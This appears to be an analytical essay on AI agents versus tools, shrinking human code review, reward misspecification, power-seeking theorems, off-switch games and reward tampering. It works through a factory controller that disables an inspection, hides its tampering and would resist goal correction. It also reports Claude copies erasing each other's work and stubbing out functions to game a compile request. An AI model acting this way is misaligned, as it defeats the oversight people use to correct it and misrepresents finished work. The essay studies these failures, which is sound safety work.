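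In some tasks, a fixed set of data may contain nothing to learn from. A robot arm moving at random will almost never grip an object, so a recording of its movements would include hardly any successes. A program that controls the arm can try its best guess, learn from the result and try again. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in recorded human Go games, then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

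Gwern finds similar choices at every level of machine learning. A network can choose which parts of an input to focus on and how long to compute before answering. During training, a program can choose the examples and how strongly each one changes the network. Other programs can design the network itself. A program can learn to make all of these decisions better than a person would by hand.

However, they differ greatly in what they let a system do to the world. A network that concentrates on one corner of a photograph gains no extra access to the world. AlphaGo's self-play changed nothing outside a simulated game, and a person can still use the finished program for advice on a move. The argument establishes that choosing data and computation helps, but most of its examples concern actions inside a computer. For experiments outside a computer, a tool can recommend the next test and a person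 can carry it out, as Karnofsky suggested. Human speed then limits the work again, which is a serious drawback when a project needs thousands of tests.

The history since 2022 also counts partly against the argument. Language models acquired most of their general ability by predicting text that people had collected, and the early ones could barely complete a task of several steps. From about 2023, a common view was that both sides of the 2012 debate had been wrong. A single system turned out to be useful for many more things than Karnofsky's side had expected, with much less agency than the institute's side had thought necessary. The agents of 2025 and 2026 have made part of that view out of date, but developers added most of the ability to act after the models already had great general ability, so reaching that level did not require letting a system act.

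GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had learned only to predict text, yet it could imitate agents well. This concerned Gwern, who had previously thought the risk of a tool developing dangerous plans within its own calculations was mostly theoretical. To act as an agent, a model that can write what an agent would do next needs only a wrapper that carries out those actions.

### Whether an agent can always match a tool

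Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, and then it behaves exactly like a tool. Where acting doesn't help, the agent can match the tool, and where acting helps, it can do better. In symbols, let $\Pi_{\text{tool}}$ be the policies open to a tool, $\Pi_{\text{agent}}$ the larger set open to an agent, and $V$ the score of a policy. The best option in a larger set cannot be worse than the best option in a smaller set inside it:

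$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{agent}}} V(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{tool}}} V(\pi)$$

This is mathematically correct, but it compares the best possible policies, and a real system has to learn its policy. Gwern says this requires enough data for the agent to learn when to stop acting, and a horizon long enough for it to benefit from experiments.

Suppose an experiment loses an agent 3 points now and earns it 1 point in every later month. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later points are worth 9 in total, so the experiment gains 6. With a factor of 0.5, they are worth only 1, so the experiment loses 2 and an agent with this shorter horizon would not run it. Bengio and colleagues recommend shorter horizons to make agents less dangerous, so a developer who follows their advice gives up some of the advantage described in the proof.

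The argument also assumes that $V$ counts everything that matters. The bank scores its system only by fraud stopped. As a tool, the system gives its list to a clerk, who phones customers. This stops 60 units of fraud and causes 5 units of harm to innocent people. As an agent, it can also freeze accounts, which stops 90 units of fraud and causes 100 units of harm. The agent scores higher on the bank's measure, 90 to 60, but subtracting the harm leaves the tool at 55 and the agent at −10. The inequality holds only for the quantity that the system maximizes, and a larger set of actions contains more ways to raise a proxy while doing damage.

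The proof also assumes that learning and access carry no risk. An agent may discover that an action is harmful only by taking it, which is much less tolerable in a payment system than in a simulated game. A system that holds a password can also leak or misuse it, even if its best policy would be never to use it. Someone who plants instructions in an email can steer an agent into making a payment, but can at most make a tool recommend one. The proof is therefore a good reason to expect agents to be more capable than tools, but it doesn't show that a bank would be safer using them.

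### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler accepted that AI would automate nearly everything but denied that this requires a general agent. He set out the argument at a workshop in January 2019, in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019). AI systems come from research and development, and they perform tasks, or provide services. Research and development is itself a collection of tasks, so developers can automate it too. Technology then improves technology, until services exist for practically every task, including the development of new services. This last service makes the whole system general, because the system can produce a program for a task when nobody has yet built one.

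Drexler gives translation as an example of a service that could exceed human ability and remain safe. A translation program can know a great deal about the world and still have translation as its only task. He treats agents as one of many kinds of product that such a system could supply, and argues that whatever drives progress does not itself have to be an agent.

Drexler also argues that human oversight need not slow basic AI research. He distinguishes between participating in a process, guiding it and monitoring it. Only participation has to delay each step, he argues, because guidance and monitoring can happen outside the main research loop. He treats applications that act on the world as a separate concern. In design work, he sees oversight as valuable because the client's wishes are part of what makes a design good. He also sees little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions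 to machines.

The systems of 2026 partly fit this description. Sumner gave each copy of Claude a narrow job, such as translating one file or checking a translation it hadn't made for errors, and together the copies formed something like a set of services. But the same general model did every job, and a written instruction kept each copy to its task. Drexler's safest cases are programs built for a bounded purpose, which limits them more firmly than an instruction does.

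Drexler's claim about competition is also weaker for people who want open-ended results. Someone who wants a machine to make money by any available means, with little supervision, gets more from a general agent than from a catalog of services. Drexler warned that advanced services could help people build dangerous agents, and that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behavior in a system of services needed more study.

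### What happened to human review

Before coding agents arrived, software companies already had an established way to approve code changes. A programmer submits a *pull request*, a proposed change that a colleague can read before it is merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this practice at a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a "2×" target for engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged within twelve months.

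The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Average output rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per developer. After allowing for company-wide changes in each month, they attribute about a 1.5-fold increase to AI, though stricter methods give smaller and less certain figures. By the end of the period, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes.

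Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. The company let much of the work bypass human reviewers rather than wait for them. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on in review fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share that an automated reviewer checked rose from about 19% to about 84%.

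The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests was growing. If 100 pull requests before the target became 310 after it, the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99, while the number that people commented on rose from 39 to about 65. Reviewers were still working but could not keep up with the volume, as expected from the speed limit when a company adds software faster than it adds reviewers.

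The obvious measures of quality changed little. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the seven days after an AI-written change, its author was more likely than usual to submit a bug fix, but the likelihood of submitting a new feature rose by almost the same amount. These results are reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

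The merge and reversal rates are much weaker evidence that oversight still works. A more lenient reviewer would also produce a high merge rate, and reversals count only mistakes that somebody noticed and chose to undo. Neither figure covers outages, security holes or code that becomes harder to maintain. Human reviewers may never have caught much, the automated ones may have caught the same errors, or the damage may take longer to appear. Deciding between these explanations would require planting known defects and counting how many each kind of review finds. He and colleagues also stress that the company was unusually favorable to AI, with no limit on spending for the tools.

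Evidence from public code on how often humans review AI-assisted work is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI. Humans at these organizations reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use throughout the period, and typically reviewed AI-assisted ones about 8 percentage points less often. But the gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI more than how reviewers treat the code. Review was rarest for contributors called "fleet operators". In repositories active throughout the period, humans reviewed about 40% of their pull requests, compared with about 50% for the same kind of contributor in early 2024, before AI agents were in use.

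Open-source projects may be even laxer. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review, and that those from contributors with little stake in the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five agents it covers drew more comments than human ones, even though projects merged them faster. The number of comments and the share of pull requests reviewed can evidently move in different directions.

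### One engineer and a million lines

Sumner's translation of Bun reduced human review much further. He ran about 50 automated workflows, up to four at once, with 16 copies of Claude each. In a typical workflow, one copy wrote code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw the changes but not the reasoning behind them, so that the first copy's assumptions would not influence them. At its peak the system wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The final change added just over a million lines, and a person would have had to read more than 60 lines a minute, day and night, to read them all within the 11 days.

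Sumner therefore supervised the process instead of approving each change. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, read the resulting guide, and tried the workflow on three files before running it on all 1,448. While it ran, he looked for recurring mistakes in the outputs and had Claude change the workflow's instructions to prevent them. He also compared much of the old code with the new himself, and checked that the tests were really running before he merged the result.

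He had to step in about two minutes into the full run, when copies of Claude began using commands that hid or erased one another's unfinished work. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, or turn into a working program, some copies replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders, which met the wording of the request but defeated its purpose. He fixed both problems by changing the instructions, but he used the operating system to limit memory and processing for tests that could exhaust the machine. The machine still crashed several times.

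The new version passed Bun's full set of tests on every platform, and Anthropic has shipped it inside Claude Code since June. Willison (2026) independently found signs of it in his own copy of Claude Code. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the same work. He was not a neutral judge, because he works for Anthropic, which had bought Bun, and he used an Anthropic model before its release.

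He also lists 19 known regressions, things that used to work and then broke, all of which the team has since fixed. In one, a line of code looked the same in both languages, but Rust removed it from the version that users receive, so the feature worked when programmers tested it but failed for some users. The automated reviewers missed the error. They were copies of the model that wrote the code, so they may have been prone to some of the same mistakes.

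Sumner could supervise this much code because he had unusually good ways to check it. The old program showed what the new one should do, and the tests contained more than a million checks that did not depend on the programming language. Merging the code was also separate from releasing it, which left time to find mistakes. An agent that redesigns a bank's fraud controls would have no older system to be checked against that already treats every customer correctly, and its first mistakes could freeze customers' accounts.

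## A factory controller with a fixed reward: a worked example

The quantity an agent maximizes matters a great deal when nobody can check its every action. This invented example uses numbers small enough to check by hand. A factory washes metal parts in solvent, and a filter keeps the solvent out of a nearby river. The owner connects a planning program, the controller, to the production line and gives it a fixed reward function of 1 point per unit shipped, with no penalty for pollution. The controller predicts the total reward of each available plan over 30 days and carries out the plan with the highest total.

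### Three plans

Under Plan A, the controller cleans the filter every day and ships 100 units a day.

Under Plan B, the controller skips the cleaning and ships 112 units a day, but solvent leaks into the river. An inspector visits once, at the end of day 1, and with probability 0.9 finds the leak and halts the line. If that happens, the reward is zero from then on.

Under Plan C, the controller spends part of day 1 disabling the inspection, for example by connecting the inspector's water sampler to a clean tank. It ships only 60 units that day. From day 2 it skips the cleaning and ships 112 a day.

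The expected totals over 30 days are:

- Plan A: $30 \times 100 = 3{,}000$
- Plan B: $112 + 0.1 \times 29 \times 112 \approx 437$
- Plan C: $60 + 29 \times 112 = 3{,}308$

The controller carries out Plan C. Disabling the inspection loses 40 units on day 1 compared with Plan A, but 29 days at 12 extra units each bring in 348. The controller has no rule in favor of polluting or avoiding supervision, and disabling the inspection earns no points in itself.

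The inspection cuts the value of leaking from 3,360 units to 437, and if Plan C were impossible, the controller would clean the filter. But a more effective inspection also increases what a leaking controller gains by disabling it.

The damage that the reward omits doesn't need to be large for this to be a bad result. Plan A is better than Plan C once the owner would value the damage at more than about 11 units per day of leaking. At 200 units a day, Plan C is worth $3{,}308 - 29 \times 200 = -2{,}492$ to the owner.

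A tool like the one Karnofsky proposed would run the same calculation and rank Plan C first. A manager who read "disable the water inspection" would presumably reject the plan and ask for the best one that keeps the filter clean. As with the bank's planning tool, this check works only if the report covers more than the quantity being maximized.

A real search would also be worse for the owner than this example, because it would not be limited to a list of plans somebody wrote. A controller that could switch plans from day to day would find a higher-earning one. It would clean the filter on day 1, pass the inspection and then leak for 29 days, earning $100 + 29 \times 112 = 3{,}348$ without touching the sampler. To keep the arithmetic simple, the rest of the example requires the controller to commit to Plan A, B or C, except where this fourth plan is named.

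### Shortening the horizon

If the controller counts reward over $T$ days instead of 30, Plan A earns $100T$, Plan B earns $112 + 11.2(T-1)$, and Plan C earns $60 + 112(T-1) = 112T - 52$.

| Horizon (days) | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Controller picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 112 | 60 | B |
| 2 | 200 | 123 | 172 | A |
| 4 | 400 | 146 | 396 | A |
| 5 | 500 | 157 | 508 | C |
| 30 | 3,000 | 437 | 3,308 | C |

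Plan C overtakes Plan A on day 5, so with a shorter horizon the controller would lose more reward than it gained by disabling the inspection. With a horizon of one day, it has no reason to interfere, because it does not count the reward it would lose if it were halted tomorrow. But it still leaks, since leaking earns 112 units today and cleaning earns 100. A short horizon, which Bengio and colleagues recommend as a safeguard, therefore makes this controller easy to stop but does not prevent the leak.

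Horizons of two to four days give the owner what she wants, because they are long enough for a halt to reduce the controller's total reward substantially but too short for it to gain from sabotage. Relying on finding such a window would be unwise, because it exists only while sabotage requires giving up a lot of reward. If disabling the inspection used up 5 units instead of 40, Plan C would earn $95 + 112(T-1)$ and overtake Plan A at two days, so no horizon would lead to a clean filter. A more capable system will generally find ways to interfere that sacrifice less reward, so the window is likely to close as systems become more capable, which is when it matters most.

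A discount factor has a similar effect. If the controller discounts an endless stream of daily rewards, Plan C scores highest for $\gamma$ above about 0.77, Plan B for $\gamma$ below about 0.12, and Plan A for values in between.

Developers often treat the horizon as a technical setting. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022), in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, note that researchers in a laboratory may adjust it until they get the behavior they want. After deployment, the same setting helps determine which burdens fall on other people. In their example, a driverless car with the fixed objective of minimizing travel time will behave very differently depending on whether it plans for staying in a lane, getting through a contested intersection or crossing a whole city.

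### Penalizing sabotage

The owner could instead subtract a penalty of $K$ points whenever somebody catches the controller tampering with the inspection. If this happens with probability $q$, Plan C earns $3{,}308 - qK$ on average over 30 days. The penalty deters the controller only if

$$qK > 308$$

$K$ has to exceed 616 if the chance of detection is 50%, and 3,080 if it is 10%. The second figure is more than the controller can earn in a month by cleaning the filter. The threshold also rises with the horizon $T$, because the general condition is $qK > 12T - 52$. For a controller that plans for a year, the expected penalty has to exceed 4,328.

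The controller's own actions affect the probability $q$, so the owner does not fully control it, and a penalty can give the controller a reason to conceal what it does. Suppose $K$ is 4,000 and $q$ is 10%. Plan C then earns 2,908, which is less than Plan A earns. But if the controller can halve the chance of detection by diverting 100 units' worth of production to hiding its traces, Plan C earns $3{,}308 - 100 - 0.05 \times 4{,}000 = 3{,}008$, which is again more than Plan A earns.

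The penalty also covers only the action the owner thought of. The fourth plan, in which the leak happens after the inspector has left, involves no tampering and incurs no penalty. Lambert and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of penalty terms. Designers struggle to predict where in a sequence of actions the crucial one will come.

Penalizing the pollution itself is better, because it targets the harm. A sensor in the drain could subtract 15 points for every day on which it detects solvent, and Plan C's score would drop to $3{,}308 - 29 \times 15 = 2{,}873$. The sensor reading is still only a proxy for a clean river. The controller could raise its score by sending the solvent through a different drain, or by interfering with the sensor, which would be a form of reward tampering. Other people would have to deal with whatever the sensor does not cover. Lambert and colleagues make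 this point about a car whose sensors monitor only the road surface, which leaves pedestrians to look after their own safety.

### Quantities the reward leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyze this kind of omission mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people want more of each of $L$ attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The designers give a machine a fixed proxy that includes only $J < L$ of the attributes, and the machine raises the proxy as far as it can.

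Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose the machine stopped while the river could still get dirtier. It could pollute the river a little more and use the freed resources to ship a few more units. That would raise the proxy, so the machine had not yet reached the maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome may not be bad, because the minimum might be tolerable. A factory that owns one barrel of solvent can do only limited damage. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which people end up arbitrarily worse off, whichever attributes the designers include and whatever algorithm the machine uses. The conditions are that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall low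 enough.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Assume that the four attributes start at invented values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and that none can fall below zero. As the system shifts resources toward the proxy, the values reach 5 each, where the total is 20, the highest possible. They then continue to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where the total is about 14.1.

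For the first part of this path, the proxy and the true value rise together. A company that tested the system early would correctly find that it was helping, and might conclude that the proxy was good enough. Problems appear only as optimization continues. This suggests that weak optimization of a flawed reward can be beneficial, and that the same reward can become harmful with a better optimizer.

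Designers can also go wrong by adding a small reward for something that is useful only as a step toward the real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines this mistake and includes a simple case. Reaching the goal gives a large reward $M$, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state that gives almost no reward. The proxy matches the true reward except that it also gives $M/20$ at the intermediate step. If $M$ is 100 and the agent reaches the goal once in 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal yields about 0.1 per step. Waiting at the intermediate step yields 5 per step, so the agent stays there forever. Similarly, if a factory owner gave the controller a few points for keeping spare parts in stock, it could fill a warehouse with them.

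Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies for an incomplete proxy. One is to make the machine hold constant every attribute the proxy leaves out. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but the machine has to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed. The other is to let people check the results at regular intervals and revise the proxy or switch the machine off.

Regularly revising the proxy is not enough by itself. In the worst case, the machine destroys a huge amount of something the proxy leaves out, for a tiny gain in the proxy, before anyone can react, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better result by assuming that the machine is efficient, meaning that it gives up an omitted attribute only as far as this helps the proxy. People can then put the attributes they currently care most about into the proxy, let the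 machine run for a while, and choose again. This guarantees improvement as long as the machine changes the world slowly compared with how fast people respond.

Combining the two remedies reaches the best possible state. But both versions of regular revision work only if the machine leaves people able to revise the proxy, and Plan C undermines that ability.

### Instrumental goals

Other systems may have the same incentive. As Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) recount in *The Off-Switch Game*, Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-preservation is likely to be an instrumental goal, because a machine that is off cannot complete its task. Stuart Russell's version is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Some people have argued instead that a machine has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programs it to protect itself.

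In 2012, Nick Bostrom argued more broadly that some things would help agents with many different final goals in many different situations, so many kinds of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. This thesis is known as instrumental convergence. His list includes preserving themselves, keeping their current goals, improving their own thinking, and acquiring better technology and more resources. Bengio and colleagues likewise think self-preservation and power-seeking are likely to emerge whatever the initial goal.

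The factory example supports a modest version of this claim. The controller disables the inspection for the sake of shipments, and it would do the same if the reward counted bottles or bicycles. A similar calculation applies to changes in its goal. Suppose that after day 1 of Plan C the manager wants to add pollution to the reward function, which would make the controller clean the filter. Under the current function, this correction would lower the reward by 12 units a day for 29 days, or 348 in total, so the controller would give up as much as 348 units to prevent it.

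One example cannot show that such incentives are common. They arise here because the reward builds up for as long as the line runs, and because the controller loses so little reward through sabotage that it makes up the loss within the month.

### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to make "common" precise in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied Markov decision processes, the reinforcement-learning setting in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. They kept the environment fixed and asked which policies would be optimal under different reward functions.

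Suppose a system can end up in any of four states and remain there for good. In one of them it is off, and in the other three it is running and doing different things. The system maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, so it goes to the state with the highest reward. Any four different reward values can be assigned to these states in 24 ways. "Off" gets the highest value in six of them, and in the other 18 it is optimal to avoid shutdown. With a thousand possible final states, only one of them "off", avoiding shutdown would be optimal for 99.9% of the assignments.

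Turner and colleagues prove general theorems of this type. They use "most reward functions" to mean that, for any given reward function, the ways of reassigning its rewards among the states favor one option at least as often as the other. Optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown because a running system usually has many possible futures and one that is off has only one. In Pac-Man, for instance, moving into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, and avoiding the ghost tends to be optimal even for reward functions unrelated to the game's score.

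They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it in a state $s$ by

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest discounted return any policy can get from state $s$ under reward function $R$, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over reward functions. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence, and the factor in front converts the total into an amount per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay there has a power of 2/3. With three states to choose from, its power approaches 3/4 as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

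Turner and colleagues state most of the limits of these results themselves. The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, and learned policies in the real world are rarely optimal. The shutdown result is about average reward over an unlimited future. In their main illustration, the tendency disappears when $\gamma$ is 0 and rewards are identically distributed, because the agent then looks only at the next state, much like the controller with a one-day horizon. Turner and colleagues also construct an environment in which the action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

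A more basic objection to the counting is that it gives every assignment of rewards the same weight, while designers try to specify a good one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may still be hard to find a reward function without the bad incentives. They also say that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. The factory designers' own choice, 1 point per unit shipped, happens to be one of the reward functions that penalize being off.

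Two later works relax the requirement of optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the argument to a wide range of decision procedures that people can redirect toward different outcomes by changing parameters, including any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) concludes that, to the extent that learned policies optimize the reward they were trained on, they will tend to seek power for most settings of that reward. Language-model agents may optimize their training reward only partly.

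### Useful to have, or worth pursuing

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow thinks the case for instrumental convergence conflates two claims. Money, technology or power may well be useful to an agent, but it doesn't follow that the agent would be rational to pursue them, because pursuing them takes time and resources and can fail. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow says that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and build advanced technology first.

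The horizon table shows that a disabled inspection is useful to a leaking controller from the second day onward. But disabling it is worth the 40 units only if the controller plans at least five days ahead.

Gallow then tests the stronger claim with decision theory. He grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent has desires that are like a random draw from all possible desires, and asks which choices those desires are likely to favor. He finds no bias toward survival, better thinking, technology or resources, and concludes that nobody should think the agent more likely than not to make choices that promote them. He does find biases toward choices that leave less to chance, toward preserving current desires, and toward choices that allow more choices later. He judges that these biases at best weakly support the conclusion that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

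The last of the three biases is close to what Turner and colleagues found, but Gallow denies that having more options is power in the ordinary sense. A longer menu, for example, takes longer to read and may make people with a shorter one resentful.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* goes further, arguing that rationality does not even require an agent to keep its goals. If this is right, it removes one reason to expect that any rational agent would resist correction. It does not help the factory owner much, because her program adds up future shipments by today's rule whether or not rationality requires it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that AI systems may desire power to some extent but doubt that they would want it strongly enough to destroy humanity, just as a state that seeks power does not necessarily destroy all its rivals. In the factory, the incentive to disable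 the inspection is worth 308 units, so a larger opposing term in the reward function would outweigh it.

Gallow's objection is good against predictions of catastrophe based on the nature of rationality alone, but it has less force against the factory example, where the reward is known. Businesses tend to reward machines for output, sales or profit rather than choose objectives at random. These rewards accumulate for as long as the machine runs, so staying on and avoiding interference help a machine achieve them. Whether a particular system has an incentive to do so depends on its actual reward, time horizon and options, which people can examine.

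### The off-switch game

The controller disabled the inspection because its reward function was fixed and it treated that function as correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask what would change if a machine were uncertain about what people want. In their off-switch game, a machine can take an action worth $U$ to a person. Its objective is to make things go well for the person, but it does not know $U$. It can act at once, which is worth $U$, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off.

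Let the action be skipping the filter cleaning for one day. With probability 0.9 the leak is harmless, and the action is worth +12 to the manager. With probability 0.1 the leak is damaging, and the action is worth −50. The manager knows which is true. For the controller, the expected values are:

- acting at once: $0.9 \times 12 + 0.1 \times (-50) = 5.8$
- switching off: $0$
- asking a reliable manager: $0.9 \times 12 + 0.1 \times 0 = 10.8$

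Asking is best, although the action looks good on average. The manager blocks it only when it would do harm, and the controller gains the 5 points that such cases would otherwise cost. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person in this game, and that it strictly gains whenever it considers both a good and a bad outcome possible. The advantage over the next best option is

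$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\big\}$$

which here is the smaller of 10.8 and 5.

The machine has reason to wait for the person's decision only if it treats that decision as information about $U$. The original controller instead treats the inspector as a random hazard, like lightning, that stops the line with probability 0.9. If a random event will stop a good action half the time, waiting for it is worth only half of 5.8, so the controller does better by acting at once.

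A system that is certain of its reward therefore gains nothing by asking. If the controller assigns a probability of 1 to the value +12, it earns 12 whether it acts or asks a perfect manager. If the manager ever makes a mistake, asking earns less.

Real managers do make mistakes. Suppose the manager errs at rate $e$ in both directions, blocking good actions and allowing bad ones. Asking is then worth

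$$0.9(1-e) \times 12 + 0.1e \times (-50) = 10.8 - 15.8e$$

which exceeds 5.8 as long as $e$ is below about 32%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the other side of this with a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is quite sure of what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

The more confident the controller is, the more accurate the manager must be for asking to be worthwhile. If the controller considers the leak harmless with probability 0.99, asking is better than acting only when the manager errs less than about 4% of the time, and asking even a perfect manager adds only 0.5 points. A delay that reduces the reward by more than 0.5 points would then make the controller act without asking. This is awkward because a system that learns usually becomes more confident.

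Developers cannot fix this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that excess uncertainty makes a machine less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also note that their game is limited because the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about $U$. If the controller could learn about the river in another way, it might disable the switch, find out for itself and then decide.

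*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game, solving it for any pattern of belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. Watching people may also not reveal what they want. In the setting of *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a machine tries to infer a person's goal from an action. If every action that is best for the true goal is also best for a different goal, seeing such an action can never make the machine certain of the true goal. A manager who orders the filter cleaned might care about the river or might only want to pass the inspection, and these goals could call for different actions once the inspector has left.

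### When the beliefs are wrong

The off-switch game offers a way to build a machine that accepts correction without special shutdown code. Researchers call such a machine *corrigible*. Under the definition quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a corrigible machine cooperates with its creators' corrections despite the usual incentives to resist. In the off-switch game, whether the machine accepts correction depends on its beliefs, which developers can get wrong.

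Suppose the true chance of damage from the leak is 10%, but a programmer enters 0.1%. The controller then calculates a value of 11.94 for acting without asking and 11.99 for asking a perfect manager, so it will bypass any manager who errs more than about 0.4% of the time. At the true 10% chance, asking a manager who errs 1% of the time is worth about 10.6, while acting without asking is worth 5.8. The wrong probability makes the controller underestimate the risk to the river and therefore bypass a manager it should consult.

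Carey (2017) develops this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the approach behind the off-switch game, in which a machine tries to maximize a person's reward without knowing exactly what it is. Carey gives the machine a choice between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The machine's code also has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes it calculate $2 + 52\theta$ instead. A faulty machine calculates that the risky option is better for either value of $\theta$, so it takes that option whatever the person recommends. When $\theta$ is 1, the result is a loss of 50, which happens in 5% of all cases. These losses lower the average result by 2.5, while the other 95% of cases can raise it by at most 1.9.

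Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty machine keeps running despite the instruction if its expected reward from continuing is positive, as it is here. It may even correctly interpret the instruction as evidence about $\theta$, but no value of $\theta$ would make it stop.

Carey then works through several repairs. If the developers hard-code the machine to shut down on command, the person can again achieve a positive result, averaging 0.9. But if the machine can avoid the situations in which the button works, the faulty version will do so, like the factory controller with the inspector's sampler. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correctly functioning machine shut down, so it produces nothing of value. A subtler repair rewards the machine for shutting down by exactly the amount it would have received by continuing. This works when avoiding the button slightly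 reduces the machine's reward, and fails when avoiding it slightly increases the reward, for example because the machine can reuse the button's parts.

This does not refute the theorems about the off-switch game, since they assume that the machine's beliefs about the reward are correct. Carey objects that a shutdown button is meant for cases where such assumptions have failed. To be safe without one, a machine would have to be suitably uncertain about everything that could matter, which is far too much to compute. Carey would prefer a small, separate shutdown module, with code simple enough to verify, that overrides the machine even when the machine's reward function or beliefs contain large errors. The machine would also need a slight incentive to keep the module and none to remove it, and Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a system. In the factory, the module could be a valve,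 on a circuit the controller cannot reach, that closes the drain whenever the manager presses a button.

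## Agents that act on their own reward signal

The factory owner could not fully trust a sensor in the drain, because the controller might interfere with it. Every reward arrives through something physical, such as a sensor, a camera or a person typing a score. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently capable agent would probably take control of whatever delivers its reward, even if the reward measured exactly what people want.

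In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied an agent modeled on AIXI that could alter its own inputs however it chose, an ability they called the "delusion box". In 2012, Yudkowsky objected that AIXI ranks policies by a signal on a wire rather than by anything in the world. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne later tried to show how an agent would discover through ordinary learning that it could alter its inputs, and why people would be harmed as a result.

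### A box, a camera and two hypotheses

Cohen and Hutter retold their main example for The Conversation. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and the agent receives the number in the picture as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a complete model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions affect the number.

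The magic box's number covers everything people care about, so the problem of an incomplete proxy doesn't arise. Any failure in this example would therefore also occur with a perfect measure.

Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has experienced. The box hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box, and the camera hypothesis is that reward equals the number the camera sees. The two numbers have always matched because nothing has ever come between the box and the camera. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen adds further candidates, such as the number that travels down the wire behind the camera.

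If the box hypothesis is right, the agent can raise its reward only by improving the world, but if the camera hypothesis is right, holding a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera works just as well. The agent can find out which is right by trying this.

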